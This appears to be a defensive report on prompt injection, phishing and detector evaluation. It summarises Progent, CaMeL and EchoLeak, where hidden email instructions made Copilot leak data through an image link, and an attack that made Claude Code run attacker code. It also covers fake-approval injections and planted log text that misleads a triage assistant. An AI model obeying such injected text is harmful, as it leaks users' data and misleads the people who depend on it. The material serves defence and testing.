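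They took eight AgentDojo tasks from each of three kinds of work, paired each task with every injection for that kind of work, and ran the whole test three times. Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a necessary, already authorised step, hoping the rule-writing model would permit it. Each cell in the table gives the result with no defence, with Progent, and with Progent under the adaptive attack.

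| Kind of work | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% / 1.9% / 3.7% | 31.9% / 31.9% / 31.0% |
| Slack messages | 58.3% / 10.8% / 4.2% | 47.5% / 20.8% / 19.2% |
| Email, calendar and files | 0% / 0% / 0% | 56.3% / 28.5% / 27.1% |
| Average | 25.8% / 4.2% / 2.6% | 45.2% / 27.1% / 25.8% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but that attack was probably weak. On average it succeeded less often than the static one, perhaps because the reassuring wording meant for the rule-writer was also less likely to make the agent follow the injection. The zero success rates for email, calendar and files are not evidence about Progent, since the small model ignored those injections even without it.

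With the protection, the agent completed about 26% of tasks, down from 45%, and needed around 15 times as many model calls per task. The entire drop was in messaging and office tasks, while banking was almost unaffected.

The researchers did not test CaMeL or a stronger agent, nor did they test attacks optimised with access to the model's internals. They also left out attacks that use only actions the rules already permit, which they say they will study next.

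### Attacks that stay within the rules

In November 2026, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon tested that last kind of attack in *Beyond Instruction Override*. They built 90 cases in which the attacker corrupts the agent's existing task instead of giving it a new one. In one, an agent has to settle a dispute about a damaged item. The platform's order record allows a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence cites a false policy that would raise it to $1,074.99. The agent is supposed to issue a refund, so a rule that permits refunds won't stop it from refunding the wrong amount.

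Across five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, these attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time with no defence and 15.4% with Progent. In the two models the team examined more closely, Progent blocked only 8 of 116 corrupted actions. CaMeL cut the attack success rate to 1.3%, but it completed 13.3% of the tasks when there was no attack, compared with 95.3% for undefended agents.

A defence that removes suspicious text before the agent reads it did better than Progent, letting 6.6% of attacks succeed while the agent completed 98% of normal tasks. Filters are therefore still worth having alongside fixed rules. Attacks got past this filter much more often when they made false statements of fact (12.1%) than when they gave the agent a new goal (2.4%).

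Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting each important value only from a source with the authority to set it. In the refund case, software would take the amount from the order record, and nothing the buyer wrote could change it. This works only where such a record exists.

### EchoLeak and the barriers after the filter

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal internal data by sending one email. Researchers at Aim Labs found it in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the outsider's email along with internal files. Hidden instructions in the email made Copilot put confidential details into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's program then tried to load the image, which sent the details out without the employee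 clicking anything.

Microsoft's injection filter had missed the email because it read like an ordinary business request. Several later barriers could still have stopped the leak.

| Barrier | The gap | What would have closed it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | Copilot combined an outsider's email with internal files | Keep outside email out of answers that use confidential files |
| Links in the answer | The software that removed links missed one way of writing them | Remove every link and image that the model writes, in any format |
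| List of approved sites | An approved Microsoft service could pass a request on to an outside address | Approve only services that cannot forward requests |

Either of the first two fixes alone would have stopped the attack. The third would have stopped the automatic leak, but an employee could still have clicked a link. All three work even if the model follows every injected instruction.

Reddy and Gujral also recommend labelling outside text so that the model never follows commands in it. This protection is weaker because it depends on the model acting on the label, and adaptive attacks usually get past such defences.

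Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft knew of no case in which the flaw was used against customers. It also describes Shadowleak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. Shadowleak sent the stolen data out from the provider's servers, so a customer who monitored only its own network and computers could have missed it. In such cases, the customer depends on the provider to install the barrier.

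### Asking a person first

A product can require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending data outside the company, deleting a mailbox or making a payment. Copilot in Outlook, for example, can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Quarantining an email is less risky to automate, because someone can release it later.

People approve too much when a product asks too often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a programming agent and approved its actions. Partway through, one approval request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6% of the testers rejected. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

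Anthropic used the result to justify replacing most approval requests with an automatic check, and the testers had no project of their own at stake. But another experiment supports it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed requests one at a time approved 40% of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. Among the study's first 94 participants, rules that users wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than individual approval did, so security staff should probably write the rules instead.

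Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the company had shown to testers. But the check is also a model and can make mistakes. Even after Anthropic strengthened it, the check missed 7% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had designed to get past it.

Human approval is more likely to work if requests are rare and contain facts the model didn't write. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to wear reviewers down with requests or to show them harmless-looking summaries. A payment screen should therefore take the amount and the account number from the payment order, not from the agent's description of it.

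### A triage assistant that cannot close alerts

These rules don't stop a model from writing something false, and neither does an output check that searches only for known secrets. Shi and colleagues and CaMeL's designers both exclude from scope attacks that affect only an agent's text. For a product that mainly writes verdicts, the best remedy may be to limit the harm a wrong verdict can cause.

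Suppose a triage assistant in a security operations centre can read alerts, add notes to them and escalate them to an analyst, but cannot close them. An attacker plants text in a log claiming that the administrator has approved the activity, and the assistant treats the claim as true. The alert stays open, with a misleading note attached.

That helps only if someone eventually reads the alert. If analysts never reach the bottom of the queue, an alert that the assistant has moved there might as well be closed. The software can prevent this by letting the assistant raise an alert's priority but never lower it:

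$$p = \max(p_{\text{rule}},\ p_{\text{model}})$$

Here $p_{\text{rule}}$ is the priority set by the detection rule that raised the alert, and $p_{\text{model}}$ is the priority set by the assistant. If the rule gives an alert a 4 out of 5 and a misled assistant gives it a 1, the alert keeps its 4. A timer can pass any high-priority alert to a second analyst if nobody has opened it within an hour. The system should also escalate an alert if the assistant refuses to answer or gives an unreadable answer.

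Some attacks would still work. If the rule gives an alert a 1 and only a careful reading would have raised it to a 4, planted text can keep it at 1. An attacker could also provoke hundreds of escalations to bury the important one, so the software needs to group similar alerts and limit how many the assistant can push to the top.

The design also gives up much of the saving that companies want from automation, because people still have to close every alert. A team could recover some of it by letting ordinary code close alerts that an independent record explains. For example, the code could close an alert about a network scan if the scan's address and time match an entry in the company's maintenance calendar, but not merely because a log entry mentions maintenance.

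### Logins that a fake site cannot steal

The same principle protects people from fake login pages. A passkey or a hardware security key replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The website stores the public key, and the user's device keeps the private one. At login, the website sends a random challenge and the device signs it.

The browser allows the device to use a private key only on the domain where the user registered it. A lookalike domain has no matching key, so even a victim who believes the site is real has nothing to give the criminal. A one-time code gives much less protection, because the victim can type it into the fake site and the criminal can enter it on the real one within seconds.

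The protection fails if the account still accepts a password as a fallback, or if the help desk will reset a login for anyone who sounds like the employee. It also doesn't stop malware from stealing a session after the user logs in, or a scammer who asks for money instead of a password.

### Calling back and requiring a second approver

Before making a payment, the employee can end the conversation and call the supposed sender on a number the company had on file before the request arrived. A number from the email or the caller is useless for this check, and so is the number on the phone's display, which criminals can fake. At Arup, a call to the finance chief's known number would probably have reached the real person instead of a deepfake.

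Companies can also require two people to approve a large payment or a change of bank details. This adds little protection if the second person relies on the first, as at Fideuram, where the head of finance got the request from the already deceived chairman. The second approver should check the evidence, such as a record of the call back, not just a colleague's signature.

Neither rule depends on anyone recognising a fake, but the company has to apply both to everyone, because criminals often pose as the person most able to demand an exception.

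### What staff training achieves

Many companies rely instead on teaching staff to spot phishing. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months in 2023. Each month, every employee received one of ten simulated phishing emails. The researchers randomly assigned the employees to five groups. Employees in four of the groups saw training material if they clicked the link, while those in the control group saw only an error page.

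Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average than untrained ones. Click rates varied far more by email, from 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. Employees who had just taken the hospital's compulsory annual course clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year earlier, so the course had no measurable effect.

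One reason is that few people read the material. Depending on the type of training, between 37% and 51% of sessions ended immediately, and employees completed only 24% of all sessions. Those who had finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on later emails than those who hadn't, but people who finish exercises may already be more careful. Each additional completed session with static pages was associated with about 18% higher odds of clicking.

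Earlier field trials also found little or no benefit from training. In a 15-month study of 14,000 corporate employees by Lain and colleagues, those who received training clicked more often than those who didn't. A smaller study by the same group found a slight benefit, but emails that only warned of consequences for failing again worked equally well. Most of the positive results come from laboratory studies, where volunteers spend several minutes on material that employees close within seconds.

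These trials measured clicks on links, so they don't show whether training can teach an accounts department to follow a call-back rule, which may be easier to learn than recognising every new deception. A slightly lower click rate makes little practical difference in an organisation of this size, because even at the least effective email's 1.8% click rate, about 360 of 19,789 people would click.

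### A cloned voice asks for new bank details

Suppose an accounts clerk gets a call from the finance manager of a supplier, whom the clerk has known for years. The voice is a clone. The caller explains that the supplier has changed banks and asks the company to pay a $48,000 invoice, due today, into the new account. The company's procedure has five steps:

1. The clerk writes down the request and ends the call, without agreeing to anything.
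2. The clerk calls the supplier on the number in the company's records, which dates from before the request.
3. If the supplier confirms the change, the clerk enters the new account and records who confirmed it and when. The payment system doesn't let the clerk activate it alone.
4. A second employee, who hasn't spoken to the caller, checks that record and the phone number before activating the account.
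5. The system waits two working days before the first payment to the new account and notifies the supplier's existing contacts.

The fraud should fail at the second step, because the real finance manager knows nothing about a new bank. The clerk doesn't have to judge whether the voice is real, and a better voice clone wouldn't help the criminal.

The caller may object that the phone number has changed too. The company should treat that as another change to the supplier's record and confirm it through a different known contact. Otherwise a criminal could change the number one month and the bank account the next.

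The procedure can still fail if the criminal has diverted the supplier's phone line or has an accomplice at the supplier. The notice in the final step may not help if the criminal also controls the supplier's mailbox, so it should go to more than one person. If the request is genuine, the supplier gets its money two days late. The company can avoid most complaints about this delay by putting the waiting period in its contracts.

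## How can a buyer tell whether a detector is good enough?

The most reliable way to judge a detector is to plant attacks in the organisation's own mail and logs, run the detector on them, and count how many alarms staff would have to check for each attack it catches. Published scores are a poor substitute because they can vary widely between benchmarks. At the same false-positive rate, one detector caught 95% of the injections in a well-known benchmark and 2% in another. Few independent tests of commercial products exist, so most buyers have to do some testing themselves.

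### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a company receives one million emails a day, ten of which are attacks. A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate catches about ten attacks and wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless emails, so only about 1% of the emails it flags are attacks.

Half the alarms would be real if the false-positive rate were

$$q = \frac{d\,\pi}{1-\pi} = \frac{0.99 \times 0.00001}{0.99999} \approx 0.00001$$

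or about 1 in 100,000. Here $d$ is the detection rate and $\pi$ is the share of emails that are attacks. Since $d$ is close to 1, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the share of attacks. Improving the detection rate from 99% to 100% would catch one more attack every ten days and leave the workload almost unchanged.

The same detector looks much better where attacks are more common.

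| Attacks per million emails | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |

A detector might work well on emails that employees have reported as suspicious but overwhelm the security team if it screens all incoming mail.

A second, slower model that examines only the flagged emails can reduce false alarms. If it catches 95% of the attacks among them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 9 real and 10 false alarms remain each day, and the combined detection rate falls to 94%. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because a newsletter about prompt injection could easily trigger both. If the second model wrongly flags 30% of the harmless emails that the first one flagged, 300 false alarms remain and only 3% of alarms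 are real.

Measuring a very low false-positive rate also takes many harmless items. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ independent harmless items, its true rate could be as high as about $3/n$ (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 harmless emails with no false alarms. This company receives that many in a few hours, so it can run the detector for a day without letting it block anything, and have people read only what it flags. This trial doesn't measure missed attacks, because nobody reads the unflagged mail.

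### Testing on the organisation's own material

A detector's false-positive rate on ordinary prose can badly understate its rate on the records that an AI agent's tools return, such as calendar entries and order details. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen freely available or license-gated detectors on such records from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk. ProtectAI's second detector wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails, but 30% of the harmless AgentDojo records and 67% of those from τ-bench. PIGuard gave the harmless message "Password updated" a score of 1.00, the highest possible. A product that stopped a job whenever PIGuard flagged a record would have stopped 60% of the AgentDojo jobs with no attacker involved.

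Detection rates varied just as much. The next table shows the share of injections that five of the detectors caught when Liu set each one to a false-positive rate of 1%. BIPIA is an older benchmark of injections in emails, tables and answers about code.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100% |
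| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 examples from BIPIA. Liu used only BIPIA attacks that were missing from that training data, but the surrounding emails and tables resembled those in it. Familiar attack wording mattered less than this familiar context. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52% of the records containing those texts and 56% of the records containing the other nine. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both sets of agent records, was trained on similar-looking records but on none of the benchmarks' attacks.

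A buyer should therefore test a product that will read firewall logs on injections in firewall logs, in the format that reaches the model. Liu's detection rates are also upper bounds, because the attacks were static and Liu chose each threshold using the test data. The test sets were small too, so although Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on 339 harmless AgentDojo records, its true false-alarm rate on such records could still be nearly 0.9%.

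The harmless material should include texts that quote or resemble attacks, such as security bulletins and incident reports, because security teams receive many of them. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results for a detector called Granite on NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Technical manuals also cause false alarms because they are full of commands. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a set of combined defences wrongly filtered or scrutinised about 1 in 18 harmless documents, mostly ones worded like instructions.

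### A test that a buyer can run

A buyer needs to test the actual product with the settings their organisation will use. A simulation can't replace this test. Pandey and Bhujang found that their simulated analyst badly mispredicted GPT-4o mini's results.

1. **Collect harmless material.** Take several weeks of mail or logs for each intended use, and add security bulletins, manuals, newsletters with hidden formatting and messages in every language the organisation uses.
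2. **Write attacks for each task.** If the product labels alerts, try to get a false "benign". If it writes summaries, try to make it leave out the intrusion.
3. **Let the attacker retry.** Give a tester the product's responses and a fixed number of attempts, and record the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts.
4. **Repeat every item.** Run each one at least five times and record the worst result as well as the average.
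5. **Count missing answers separately.** Record refusals, timeouts and unreadable output in their own columns, for attacks and harmless items alike.

Buyers can base some of their test attacks on existing ones. In *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, the cloud company Lambda describes sorting 1,433 successful attacks from a competition, many of which weren't specific to one kind of job. A fake approval from a vice-president, for example, resembled a trick that worked on an agent ordering industrial supplies. A buyer still has to put these attacks into its own documents, because the surrounding text strongly affected Liu's results.

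Anyone who uses a language model to write test material should choose a model from a different developer than the detector's. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) found in *BELLS-O* that a small Mistral model scored about 97% at spotting harmful requests, some of which another Mistral model had written. When they had a different model reword those requests, its score dropped to 94%, while the other detectors' scores changed little.

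The third step is there because adaptive attacks break most defences. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the EU's AI Act and two NIST documents call for testing against attackers, but don't specify how many turns of conversation a test must cover or which attacks it must include. A vendor could therefore claim that a single-attempt test meets them, though results from Cisco's researchers suggest that it wouldn't satisfy a strict reading of these documents.

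The fifth step can change the reported detection rate more than a better model would. For example, a product might flag 60 of 100 attack emails, pass 10 and give no answer on 30. Its detection rate is 60% if it lets those 30 through, 86% if the tester excludes them and 90% if it blocks them. *BELLS-O* excludes responses without a verdict and counts a block by the AI provider as a detection. That may be reasonable for a leaderboard, but a buyer needs to score both cases by what its own product would do.

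### What Talos found in 66 settings

Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter* describes a 2026 comparison of 66 model and reasoning settings, all from Anthropic and OpenAI. The models examined 80,054 simulated log records covering six hours at an invented company and judged whether they were real or synthetic, on a scale from 0 (real) to 100 (synthetic). All the records were synthetic, so higher scores were better.

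Each panel consisted of four runs of the same model in different roles, such as threat hunter or network analyst. Talos ran five panels per setting and used the median of their average scores. Here are six of the top ten settings, all of which used versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

| Version and reasoning effort | Median score | Lowest to highest | Minutes per panel | Cost per panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
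| Sol, ultra | 96.25 | 95.00–98.00 | 34 | $55.48 |
| Sol, max | 90.00 | 88.75–92.75 | 32 | $53.88 |
| Sol, extra high | 92.75 | 92.00–95.75 | 25 | $38.55 |
| Sol, high | 87.25 | 70.25–89.50 | 17 | $28.58 |
| Sol, low | 73.00 | 57.25–77.50 | 6 | $5.45 |
| Luna, low | 58.25 | 46.00–74.00 | 3 | $0.39 |

A team running 200 such investigations a day would pay about $11,000 a day for the best setting and $78 for the cheapest in the table. Extra reasoning nearly always cost more but didn't reliably improve the score. Sol did worse at "max" than at "extra high", and Luna's score fell with every increase in effort. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 8 points between medium and high, then lost 9.5 at the next level.

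A high median score did not guarantee consistency. Sol at high effort had a median of 87.25, but one of its five panels scored only 70.25. In a security operations centre, a weak run like that might be the one that examines a real intrusion.

Some models and settings often gave no usable answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never broke the required format at low or medium effort, but did so in 10 of 27 attempts at high effort and 15 of 29 at max. Talos dropped Anthropic's Fable from the comparison because safeguards had blocked 21 of 31 early attempts, even though Talos had vetted access.

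The scores are weak evidence of which model is the better analyst. Talos included no real logs for comparison, so a model that called everything synthetic would have scored 100. Sol may be better at noticing signs of forgery, or it may just be more suspicious, and only testing with real logs could show which. The models also weren't asked to find an attack, and nobody had planted instructions in the logs.

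Talos's method for choosing between settings is more useful than its ranking. Talos first discarded any setting that another one matched or beat on all four of its measures (score, cost, time and consistency). A buyer can then set a minimum score and limits on the other three, and remove the settings that fail. Talos included the cost of failed attempts, but didn't measure the failure rate separately. Buyers should add it as a fifth measure, because a model that refuses one job in five creates extra work but can still have a good median score.

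### Thousands of attacks, but few techniques

Vendors sometimes cite the number of attacks they have tested or trained their product on. This number can be misleading if most of the attacks are rewordings of each other. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied two automated red-teaming tools, which attack a model to find its weaknesses so that its developer can train it to resist such attacks. Both tools learn from their successes, so they tend to reuse whatever worked, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished.

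A tool called PISmith attacked Qwen3-4B successfully on 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. He et al. trained copies of the model on each collection and tested them against three kinds of attack absent from the training data. They repeated this with Llama 3.1 8B and with two training methods. The table shows how many of 40 tasks the most effective of the three attacks succeeded on.

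| Model and training method | After training on RL-Hammer's attacks | After training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward for good outcomes | 11 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward for good outcomes | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct actions | 6 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying correct actions | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but two of those differences were only one or two tasks. Even the difference between 19 and 11 could partly be chance. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) adds that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on the unprotected Qwen model. The experiment is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but much weaker evidence that it makes the defence worse.

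He and colleagues also looked for repetition directly. A language model described the technique behind each attack, software reduced the descriptions to a set of common techniques, and another model judged how well these techniques explained unseen attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen and 0.35 for Llama, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first few rounds. Both tools try to encourage variety by rewarding differences in wording, but RL-Hammer could earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

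The team's own tool is given an extra reward for successful attacks that use a new technique, and its collections reached about 0.60 and 0.77. Against models trained with the complete PIPETTE system, attackers who had around 250 attempts at each of the 40 tasks still succeeded on up to 10% of them. That is better than any result in the table, though the improvement is also partly due to a different training method.

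A buyer should ask how many attack techniques a vendor's test covered, how often each one succeeded, and how well the product still does its normal work. After Llama learned to copy correct actions from RL-Hammer's collection, attacks on it had a low success rate, but it completed only 15% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%.

### Reading a vendor's claim

"99% accurate" could describe a detector that flags nothing, if 99% of the test items were harmless. An accuracy claim needs to come with at least this information:

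- the product version, the model and the settings, including the threshold
- the detection rate and the false-positive rate at that same threshold
- the number and source of both the attacks and the harmless items
- any overlap between the test material and the training data
- how many attempts the attacker had, and what feedback
- what counted as a success, and how the tester scored missing answers
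- who ran the test, who paid and who chose the attacks.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test the automatic check that replaces most approval requests in Claude Code. The test used 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each run ten times, and the attack success rate was 0.00%.

This claim does well on some of the points because it gives the size of the test and an outside firm ran the test, although Anthropic paid for it. But the 720 runs repeat 72 scenarios ten times each, so they don't test 720 different attacks. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper limit on the true rate would be about 0.4%, but with only 72 independent scenarios it is about 4%. The figure also doesn't measure false alarms, since a check that blocked every action would score 0.00% too.

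The biggest gap in testing concerns the attacker. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, wrote an attack on Claude Code that succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. It arranged the material so that the agent's ordinary steps would run the attacker's code, without instructing the model to do anything harmful. A test that counts only how often a model obeys injected instructions could miss this kind of attack.

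The 0.00% figure and Rehberger's result can both be correct, because the two tests used different attacks. In a third test of the same feature, Apollo Research's attacks got past the strengthened check 7% of the time. A buyer who expects attackers to study the product should give the most weight to tests in which the attackers studied it.

### Who tests commercial products independently?

Few independent researchers test commercial detectors, at least for prompt injection. Liu tested no closed commercial services, and Shah tested two, from Microsoft and Google, on only 32 attacks in logs. *BELLS-O* covers more, with 33 systems from 17 developers, and none of its researchers work for the vendors. On two public collections of injected prompts, Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 95.6% of attacks with 14.4% false positives, while PIGuard caught 92.1% with 0.3%.

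Those prompts were not emails or logs, and PIGuard's 2.1% on AgentDojo shows that such a score may be a poor guide to performance on other material. Even a 0.3% false-positive rate would mean 3,000 false alarms per million emails. General-purpose models caught at most 69.2%, but the comparison is unfair to these models because Waibl and colleagues asked them to look for harm, not injection.

A more relevant test may be coming. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) describes a plan to test commercial filters with their default settings, repeated runs and eight kinds of harmless material, including security training and quoted attacks. *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), a listing by the industry testing-standards body AMTSO, gives a start date of 4 April and a publication date of 20 July, but no results appear to be public.

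If results appear, buyers should look at more than the total score. A product gets 100% for an attack it blocks and logs, and 25% for one it only logs. If every attack counts equally, a product that logged every attack and blocked none would score the same as one that blocked and logged a quarter of them and missed the rest. NSS Labs, another testing company, has also published a method for testing products of this kind, but apparently no product results.

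Other comparisons come from companies that sell security products. In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compare their company's product, DKnownAI Guard, with three competing products from Amazon, Microsoft and Lakera. *AIRQ* (2026) is billed as an independent rating, but Adversa AI, a security vendor, led it. It also rates AI agents rather than the detectors that protect them.

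Buyers of anti-phishing products have more test results to consult. AV-Comparatives' *Single Product Tests and Reviews* lists a quarterly comparison of these products. It also lists tests of scam detectors from Trend Micro and McAfee, but each vendor commissioned the test of its own product. When a lab publicly names only the products that passed a certification test, a buyer can't tell whether a missing product failed or never took part. AV-Comparatives does this in its *Process Injection Certification Test 2026* (2026), which covers a malware technique unrelated to prompt injection.
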